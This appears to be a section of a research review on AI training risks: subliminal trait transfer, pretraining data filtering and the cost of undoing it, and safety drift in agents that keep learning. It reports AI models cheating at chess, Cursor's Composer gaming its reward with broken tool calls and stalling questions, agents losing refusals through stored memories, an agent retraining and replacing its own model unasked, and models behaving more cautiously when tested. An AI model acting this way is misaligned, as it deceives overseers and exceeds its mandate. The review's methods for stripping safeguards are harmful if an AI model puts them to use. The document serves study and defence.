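The documents in that experiment described the behaviour they encouraged. A model can also pass on a trait through text that never mentions it, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats part of it.

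Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and the researchers discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. They fine-tune a "student", usually another copy of the same model, on what remains. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from a model without the trait. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misalignment from teacher to student, and they used code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

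Their explanation relies on the teacher and student having started from the same weights. Suppose a model has only two weights. The weight u mostly controls its numbers, and v controls its liking for owls but also affects its numbers slightly:

number output = u + 0.1v

Raising v by 1 makes the teacher fond of owls and raises its number output by 0.1. The student still has the old weights. Training it to match the teacher's number output changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the output. The student's v therefore rises, though only a tenth as much as u, and the student becomes slightly fonder of owls.

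The same holds for a model with any number of weights. If d is the small change in weights that produced the teacher, and J records how strongly each weight affects each output, the student's first training step is proportional to JᵀJd (assuming that training reduces the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs). The part of this step that points along d is proportional to |Jd|², which can't be negative. The student therefore doesn't move away from the teacher's trait at first, whatever the text is about. In a model with different initial weights, v might be unrelated to owls, so the argument doesn't apply.

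Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, but found almost none in Ministral 8B. In an extreme case, Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control student. The effect reversed for some traits, and students of teachers that favoured dogs, elephants or tigers named those animals less often. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's numbers from the control numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, similarly warn that standard checks of training data would miss the signal. But they found traces of it in the weight changes the data would cause, which might one day provide a better check.

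Studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the standing instructions in the input. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with none. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later produced the effect by updating all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't necessary, but this doesn't change the finding about instructions.

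Tang and colleagues also found that preferences can transfer between a teacher and student that don't share initial weights, training data or design, but that transfer is much stronger when they do. When both were copies of the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among those students. When the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, only 19 per cent met that standard, and the median rise was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. Transfer between unrelated models is therefore possible, but it is usually weak and may not occur at all.

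*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that more worrying traits than a liking for owls can pass between copies of the same model. After training on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess, students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, up from 10.9 per cent. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. Ordinary text was enough to pass on a simpler ability, counting letters. A student's accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after training on 11,000 answers to unrelated questions, written by a teacher that counted letters well. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, when misalignment passes through harmless data, the teacher determines the direction of the change and the data determine its size.

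### When models write more of the web

Developers already train on model-written text deliberately, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. As people publish more of what models write, web crawls will also collect more of it by accident. A filter can remove pages that contain dangerous instructions or praise deception. But it would not catch an ordinary gardening page written by a model with a hidden fault, and training on that page might still pass some of the fault to the new model.

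The experiments make this risk plausible, but their conditions differ greatly from training on a web crawl. The students trained on data from one teacher at a time, and the strongest effects occurred between copies of the same model. A crawl mixes text from many models and many people, and a new model starts from new random weights. The risk is probably greater when a developer continues training an existing model on text from a close relative. This could happen when the developer generates training data with its own models, or when text from an open-weight model's thousands of descendants appears online.

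Model-written text can also influence a model through its content. Tice and colleagues added AI-written documents that changed the models' choices by openly describing how AI systems behave. Some developers use models to rewrite web pages as cleaner training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, so developers can't rely on rewriting to clean the data.

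### From small models to frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, train on far more text than the models in these experiments. Claude Opus 5 trained on more than ten trillion tokens, at least 38 times as many as the largest model in the poisoning study. The 250 planted documents would make up at most one in 24 million of those tokens. In the study's main comparison, the amount of training text varied only about 22-fold. The number of documents needed to poison a model hardly changed across that range, so it's reasonable to expect it to stay low for frontier models, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

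Frontier companies also train their models more extensively after pretraining. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, and most of their safety examples were about misuse by people rather than misconduct by the AI. More relevant training could remove more of what the models learned in pretraining. However, the behaviour that Hu and colleagues planted survived reinforcement learning and was strongest in their largest model.

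The most direct evidence from large commercial models is for subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues demonstrated in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. However, they fine-tuned finished models, so their results show little about pretraining. Van der Weijden and colleagues could not repeat those tests because OpenAI no longer offered the fine-tuning service they needed.

A frontier developer could test the effect of web text without pretraining a second model from scratch. Tice and colleagues produced some of their largest changes with a final stage of one billion tokens, less than 0.2 per cent of the total. A developer could add such a stage to one copy of a pretrained model, give a second copy the same amount of ordinary text, and then put both through the usual safety training. Outsiders can't do this because they would need the model's weights from before its safety training.

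## Tests of safeguards built to survive retraining

The pretraining experiments altered a model's behaviour by changing its pretraining data. Data filtering uses the same approach as a safeguard. It removes harmful information from the data so that the model has little knowledge of it, even if an attacker trains away the model's refusals.

Safeguards are hardest to maintain in open-weight models, because users can remove the ones that run outside the model and the developer can't recall any copy. An attacker who uses a hosted model has to get past the company's checks on every attempt and may lose the account. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can try as often as their budget allows, without anyone else seeing the failed attempts.

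In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. How hard safeguards are for a typical user to remove therefore matters less than how hard they are for the most skilled person who is willing to remove them and share the model.

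### Resistance as a number of steps

Researchers can measure tamper resistance as the least training that restores a blocked ability. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, express it as a "hitting time". This is the number of training steps an attack needs before the model's loss, a measure of its errors on the blocked task, falls to a chosen level:

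τ(θ, A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

Here θ is the released weights, A is the attacker's training procedure, and θₜ is the weights after t steps. L is the loss on the blocked task, and ε is the level at which the tester counts the ability as restored. E is the average over chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. If the loss never falls to ε, the hitting time is infinite. A developer who wants a guarantee needs the lowest value of τ across every attack an adversary could run.

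Suppose a blocked model starts with a loss of 0.5, the tester sets ε at 0.05, and each step of the attack removes 19 per cent of the remaining loss. The loss is 0.061 after ten steps and 0.049 after eleven, so the hitting time is 11. Steps twice as large might remove 36 per cent each time and get the loss below ε in six. A laboratory that tried only the smaller steps would report almost twice the true resistance.

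Developers of new defences often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best of these defences last only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Many of these defences use "unlearning", extra training meant to make a finished model lose a piece of knowledge, but this often hides the knowledge instead. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored the knowledge.

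### A model that never read the material

*Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues published in August 2025, tested whether keeping knowledge out of a model from the start lasts longer than removing it after training. The team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They pretrained several models, some on all of their data and others on data with material related to biological weapons removed.

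Their filter has two stages. The first searches each training document for technical terms from a list that an AI model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of those terms pass immediately, as about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents did. The rest go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter drops those that score above a threshold. Because the word search needs so little computing, the whole process took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train a model.

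For the most strictly filtered model, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. A second model had the same pretraining data, but for a short final stage of training the team used the classifier to restore nearly half of the flagged documents. Much of the study's result therefore comes from a crude word list that also removed a good deal of harmless biology.

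Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included more instructional and specialist text. The team gave the models no safety training, so the tests measured their knowledge rather than their tendency to refuse requests.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent of the original questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The team found no loss of ability outside biology.

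The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the defences the team had added to finished models.

The strongest of those other defences was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal processing. It quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, much as ordinary fine-tuning accidentally erodes refusals. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. This may be the study's most useful finding for a company with no hostile intent, because a safeguard that survives harmless training doesn't need repair afterwards.

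Circuit breaking did better than filtering in some other tests, such as one where the attacker put sixteen solved questions into the model's input. Using both defences together generally worked best.

The team also had an AI model rewrite biology papers to include errors, then added these papers to the final stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that exposure to the subject, even with errors, improved the models' guesses.

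### Supplying the missing facts

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asking each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such a passage itself, and a system that keeps learning after release might retain it.

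Circuit breaking partly closed this gap by making the models worse at using the abstracts. But when the team combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the search. *Deep Ignorance* notes that a person with the same search engine could read the paper without any AI. But human experts search their own field better than beginners do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether large models trained on a field use a search engine better than those that weren't.

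The weakness could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could offer everyone a filtered model and connect it to a database of restricted biology only for trusted users.

Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering can durably remove knowledge of a whole field of science or engineering, but is much less effective against knowledge of narrow scientific topics and simple tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They leave open whether it can work for hacking.

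Results also vary with how a developer does the filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model lost a third of its advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge and kept its useful abilities. The effect was much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered models fell to chance on one of the tests. Casper and colleagues also cite a study that found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss.

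### What ten thousand steps cost

Ten thousand steps take little compute in a small model, so they are less of an obstacle than they sound. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) estimated what it takes to undo a filter. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in *Deep Ignorance*.

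A protein language model learns to fill in missing amino acids in a protein's sequence, much as a text model learns to predict words. Biologists use such models to predict properties such as how a mutation will affect a protein. The same skill could help someone design a more dangerous virus, so some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on a public protein collection with and without its viral proteins.

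Filtering worked as intended, and worked better in larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models and 0.071 in filtered ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. On other proteins, filtered and unfiltered models improved equally.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much fine-tuning the models needed to recover the basic skill of filling in missing amino acids, measured on one large group of viral proteins. The amounts are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning.

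| Weights in the model | Operations needed (billion billion) | Hours on one H100 chip | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.24–0.36 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 3.4–3.8 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 12–20 | $47–79 |

The sum for the largest model goes as follows. An H100, a chip that many companies use for AI, can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. Maiwald and colleagues assume that training achieves 34 per cent of that, so one chip performs this many operations in an hour:

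989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 3,600 ≈ 1.21 × 10¹⁸

Recovery took between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 1.21 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, that is about 12 to 20 hours, or about $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Pretraining the same model took about 5,700 × 10¹⁸ operations, by a standard rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, so undoing the filter took less than half a per cent as much computing.

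Maiwald and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to *Deep Ignorance*. Their four attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, a newer type. One thorough attack would need close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour. The rule of thumb gives a similar estimate of $42 on H100s, since training 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about 12.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. By comparison, pretraining a model of that size cost Tice and colleagues about $35,000.

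*Deep Ignorance* presents 10,000 steps as how long its models resisted the attack, while Maiwald and colleagues treat it as the most an attacker would need to restore the lost performance. On either reading, overcoming the filter costs far more than overcoming the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Qi and colleagues mostly removed for less than $0.20, though $50 would not deter anyone with serious intentions.

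The $50 covers only computing, for an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. The data on viral proteins are mostly public, but the biology papers used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack came from a collection that its owners share only with researchers who apply. An attacker without access would have to find and sort the papers, which could easily cost more than the computing. Maiwald and colleagues therefore conclude that controlling access to dangerous data may protect more than filtering does alone.

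Larger models should cost more to attack. If cost rose only in proportion to the number of weights, the *Deep Ignorance* attack would cost about $20,000 on a model with 2.8 trillion weights. The real cost could be lower, because many models of that size use only some of their weights for each token. It could also be higher, since Maiwald and colleagues found that larger filtered models needed more tokens to recover. Tse and colleagues expect that only well-resourced groups will have the computing power and skill to attack the largest open-weight models this way.

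Maiwald and colleagues trained each model once, used a single model design, and stopped pretraining earlier than the design's original developers had. Longer pretraining would probably have widened the gap that filtering creates. They tried only one kind of attack, so their figures are upper limits. They measured skill with viral proteins, which is quite different from the ability to cause harm.

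But they found that harmless training can partly undo filtering. When they fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, it regained some of its lost skill with viral ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on Wikipedia articles had restored nothing, perhaps because the articles have so little to do with the missing subject. A biology company's own data might be much closer to it. In a study of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, Scale AI and its academic partners likewise found that harmful knowledge may persist after filtering and that common techniques can recover it.

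### The same model in different numbers

Rosati and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the number of steps may be a poor measure of what a model lacks. They prove that an attacker doesn't necessarily need a long time to restore information that filtering has removed.

Their simplest example is a model that multiplies its input x by a single weight, a. The input is either 1 or −1, and the blocked ability is repeating it. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it always outputs 0. The loss is (a − 1)²/2, which has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes the model right every time. The hitting time is therefore one step, even though the released model's output contained no information about the right answer.

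Real models are far more complicated, but the example shows that a model's lack of information about a dangerous task doesn't by itself guarantee that it will be slow to learn the task.

Rosati and colleagues then tested the actual *Deep Ignorance* models. Different sets of weights can give the same answers to every question, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12, but fine-tuning may go faster from one set than from another. The researchers replaced the filtered model's weights with an equivalent set that learns quickly, and the unfiltered model's weights with an equivalent set that learns slowly. This took little computing and no new data. They then fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on questions from the biology benchmark.

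| Version of the model | Correct on the training questions | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

As released, the filtered model learned more slowly, as *Deep Ignorance* had found. After rewriting, it matched the unfiltered model on the training questions. The slow version of the unfiltered model did worse on new questions than the filtered model, although nobody had removed anything from its training data. A developer could make a model look resistant in this way, perhaps unintentionally, and an ordinary test would not reveal that the model still had the dangerous knowledge.

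Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once testers allow for this, but their figures don't quite support that. On new questions, which better test whether a model has learned a subject, the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one. That gap is uncertain, because each result averages only three runs and the runs varied by several points. The attack was also about a thirtieth as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The theory behind the rewriting covers only the simplest kind of training algorithm, so others would need their own analysis.

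Elsewhere, the paper makes a more modest claim, that the result limits what filtering can certify but doesn't show that filtering is useless. This claim is well supported. It also implies that testers who report how many steps a safeguard survived should look for the form of the model that learns fastest, because an attacker can do the same.

### What developers check before release

A company that keeps its model's weights private can screen the data that customers upload for fine-tuning, although Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't screen what others train the model on, so it has to do all its checking before release.

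Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers acted as a capable attacker would and fine-tuned the model to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking. They then compared it with other models and found that it still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. This kind of test measures how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, not how long the safeguards last. That is probably the better thing to measure for a model that anyone can change. The result depends on what other models can do at the time, and on whether the developer's attack was as good as an outsider's would be.

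Few others have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only the documents for gpt-oss described testing the effects of tampering. Developers may have run tests they didn't publish, but someone choosing among these models would have had no way to compare their tamper resistance.

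Expectations have risen since then. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They consider worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning necessary before an open release, and they rate data filtering among the most durable defences available. They also recommend releasing riskier models in stages. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way, first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group of users, and finally to the public as downloadable weights. The 2025 technical report for its earlier model, GLM-4.5, mentioned none of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for.

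The most prominent recent attempt at filtering comes from Moonshot, another Chinese developer, which announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and from its reinforcement learning exercises. It said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

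Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which allows a rare controlled comparison at the scale of a commercial model. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version 81 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent on the same test and Kimi K3, the previous version, scored 33.3 per cent. The cuts therefore put the released version below DeepSeek's model, but it kept about five-sixths of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

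The modest effect is not surprising, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the two models as sharing a base and differing mainly in their later training. Whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining is therefore probably still in the weights, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* were kept ignorant from the start. Moonshot also kept the model's general programming skills, which are most of what a hacker needs. The 81 per cent figure is for the model as released, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to recover the other 9.5 points.

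In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results for the released model in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*. On three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks, Kimi did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range. Even after Moonshot's cuts, anyone could download a model whose hacking ability would have been at the frontier of closed models five months earlier.

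## Studies of systems that keep learning after release

In the durability tests, an attacker or researcher decided when to retrain a model. A system that learns from use can change without anyone deciding to retrain it, and how it changes depends on what its users do.

Most learning after release currently happens through stored notes, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) described memory features as already in wide use and weight changes after release as a subject of research. ChatGPT and Claude can carry notes about a person from one session to the next, and coding agents can read and write files that several agents share. These systems have no update schedule, since any conversation may add a note.

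Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, updates its models' weights based on how people use them. Its Tab model suggests code as a programmer types, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect enough user reactions for the next training step. In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for its coding agent, Composer, with a new version every five hours. At that rate, more than 30 newer versions would come out during a week-long safety test of one version. Both products are only for programming. According to Wilf-Townsend (2025), *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as of December 2025.

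Composer improved by commercial measures, but it also learned to cheat. In two examples from daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, the model made broken tool calls to avoid penalties and asked needless questions to delay edits that might score badly. Neither habit is dangerous in a code editor, but the model learned both from real users rather than in a laboratory.

### Misevolution by four routes

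*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiments on the safety of systems that keep learning after release. The paper calls it "misevolution" when an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to undesirable or harmful results. The experiments tested four ways an agent can change itself: training on exercises it generates, storing memories, acquiring tools, and rearranging the steps of its work.

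To study self-training, the team tested models that other researchers had already trained, including several from Absolute Zero, a project in which a model sets itself programming problems and learns by solving them. Every model gave fewer safe answers after self-training, although the exercises contained nothing openly harmful. The team then ran the training for 200 steps, testing every ten, and found that safety declined gradually. A computer-using agent trained on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Some of the Absolute Zero models had only been pretrained before self-training, so they had few safeguards to lose. The stronger evidence comes from a safety-trained Llama model with 70 billion weights, which also became less safe.

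To test the effect of memory, researchers had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B go through three rounds of fixing real software bugs and write down strategies that had helped. They then put those strategies in its input and asked it for malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, with no change to its weights. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose by less, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, so more than half of the lost refusals did not lead to successful attacks. The researchers compared the agent with a version that had no notes, so they can't tell whether the strategies themselves weakened its refusals or any long text about coding would have done the same.

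A second memory experiment tested whether agents learn bad shortcuts. The team wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the ratings they had earned. In one medical case, where reassurance had always earned good ratings, Gemini-2.5-Pro advised a patient with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. Seven models made no unsafe choices without the histories, but with them they chose unsafely about 72 per cent of the time on average. The team designed the histories to reward a shortcut, so the result shows that agents can learn one, but not how often they would do so from real histories.

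In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Memory can therefore damage safeguards suddenly, whereas self-training weakened them gradually.

To test tools, researchers had agents write a small program for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive. The agents could later reuse it where a flaw would matter, such as on an archive built to overwrite system files. In a separate test, researchers offered agents popular software projects from GitHub, a code-sharing site, after inserting malicious code into them. To test workflow, an automatic method spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's steps to raise its score on programming problems.

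| Route | What the team measured | Before | After | With a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | Safe answers, one Absolute Zero model | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Unsafe choices, average of the models | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools, self-made | Unsafe results, average of eight models | Not measured | 65.5% | Not tested |
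| Tools, downloaded | Refusals of malicious code, Gemini-2.5-Flash | Not measured | 2.7% | 68.5% |
| Workflow | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The fix for self-training was a short round of safety training. The other fixes were sentences added to the input, such as a reminder that memories are "for reference only". None of the fixes restored the original level of safety in the cases where the team had measured it. The coding agent's refusal rate had fallen by 45 points, and the reminder recovered only 12.5 of them.

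The workflow result may have occurred without any change in how the model responds to harmful requests. The winning workflow produced three answers and picked the best, and the selection step tended to favour detailed answers. If it always chose an answer over a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals. With a 36.3 per cent chance of refusal on each independent attempt, that would happen 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³), close to the measured 5.6 per cent. Attempts at the same request aren't really independent, but the calculation shows how a step that seems harmless can remove refusals without changing the model.

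Shao and colleagues had no earlier rate to compare the tool results with, so these results are not evidence of drift. Models already write insecure code and miss malicious code in large projects. Letting an agent collect tools creates more opportunities for these weaknesses to cause damage.

An agent with the right tools may also retrain itself. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), the security company Irregular used one open-weight model to run both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. Irregular asked the agent to fix the application's wrong answers, without mentioning training. The agent fine-tuned the shared model and replaced it, which changed the application and every future copy of the agent. Agents were more likely to propose this when they had training tools and less likely when the application had an obvious fix, and they often failed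 to complete the replacement. Irregular also showed that such a change could remove a refusal the model had learned. A company could therefore end up with a system that learns by changing its weights without having decided to build one.

### Newer models and a counterexample

In February 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where several of the same researchers work, repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). The table shows the average share of unsafe choices in the four memory scenarios.

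| Scenario | No memories | With memories | With memories and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The clearest result is in customer service, where the models were almost always safe without memories and almost always unsafe with them. The reminder helped some models a great deal in sales but made two others worse. Each scenario had only ten cases, so a single case changes a model's rate by ten percentage points.

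Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe choice in any scenario, with or without memories, so a model can use these memories without copying the shortcuts in them. But it reused tools unsafely in 40 per cent of tests (24 to 56 per cent across all the models) and accepted malicious GitHub projects in 86 per cent (82 to 95 per cent across all the models). Liu and colleagues report a rate of zero before self-improvement, but they counted only failures involving a stored or downloaded tool, so an agent without one could not fail.

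A warning about outside code cut Claude's acceptance of malicious projects to 3 per cent and Gemini-3-Pro's from 95 to 3 per cent. It hardly changed the rates for Doubao, Kimi or Seed-OSS. Whether such a simple warning works seems to depend heavily on the model, so a company would need to test it on the model it uses.

Learning after release can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues ran agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an agent rewrite the file containing its core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them with 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The number of successful attacks fell for every model, from 16 to 10 for the weakest and from one to none for the strongest.

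The likely reason is that 34 of Moltbook's 100 most popular posts were about security, so the agent had spent two days reading warnings. The result comes from one rewritten file and is weak evidence about other communities, but it is consistent with the mixed results of benign fine-tuning, where what a system learns from matters as much as the fact that it learns. Agents that started with strict security instructions also tended not to change their files.

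### Losses over successive rounds

A company that repeatedly updates a model's weights needs to know whether the damage from each round adds up. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 5,000 medical examples, then on the same number in law and programming, and later added finance and science. After each round they calculated a safety score out of 100 by averaging a refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of bias.

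| Training method | Start | Medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the loss per round grew from 13.1 points in the first round to 17.9 in the third, then shrank. The total loss was 66.5 points, but a company that compared each version only with the previous one would never have seen a drop of more than 18. The order of the first three subjects made little difference, and a Mistral model of similar size lost about as much over those three rounds.

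Refusals make up a third of the score, so losing all of them would lower it by at most 33 points. Truthfulness, fairness or both must also have got much worse. The curve is therefore hard to compare with the earlier experiments, most of which measured only refusals or harmful answers.

The remedy, also called SafeAnchor, uses 500 examples to find the directions in the weights on which safety depends. During training it removes most of each update's component along those directions and penalises changes to the model's answers on those examples. After each round it checks refusals on 200 harmful requests, and if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5 per cent, it briefly retrains the model on safety examples. Over five rounds this prevented about 85 per cent of the loss of safety. After three rounds, accuracy in the new subjects was only 1.3 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

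Removing the harmful part of the updates produced most of the gain, and the check and retraining added 1.5 points. The protected directions also needed updating. When Guo and colleagues found them once and kept them fixed, the score after three rounds was 80.1 instead of 85.2. This is consistent with the theory that training gradually turns towards directions it at first avoids.

These are the best results for any remedy in this part of the literature, but they come from two old models with seven billion weights. The training data also came in clean batches, each on one subject. A system that learns from its users would get a mixture of subjects, and some users might be trying to corrupt it.

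### Why safety tests expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. CodeBot's weights change as people use it. Before release, evaluators confirm that it refuses to write malware. Over the next six months, it learns about attacks from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It also learns to refuse less, because users who object to a refusal are often legitimate and are satisfied when it complies. It may also learn to recognise the style of a formal test and behave more cautiously during one. The evaluators' report then no longer describes the model in use.

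The LessWrong post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes the same change as the loss of a "last-mover advantage". Until now, developers have been able to apply safety training after everything else a model learns. If a system keeps learning, its most recent training comes from whatever job it is doing. The post compares this with people at work, who may become less honest when they bill by the hour or more manipulative when they work in sales.

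Losing the last move would also weaken data filtering, because an attacker could supply the missing material one message at a time, which is harder to detect than a file of fine-tuning data. The post adds two concerns that are more speculative. A system that remembers its own reflections might revise its values, as a philosopher might start from ordinary moral intuitions and end up a utilitarian. Copies that share a memory might pass changed values to one another.

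### What the argument rests on

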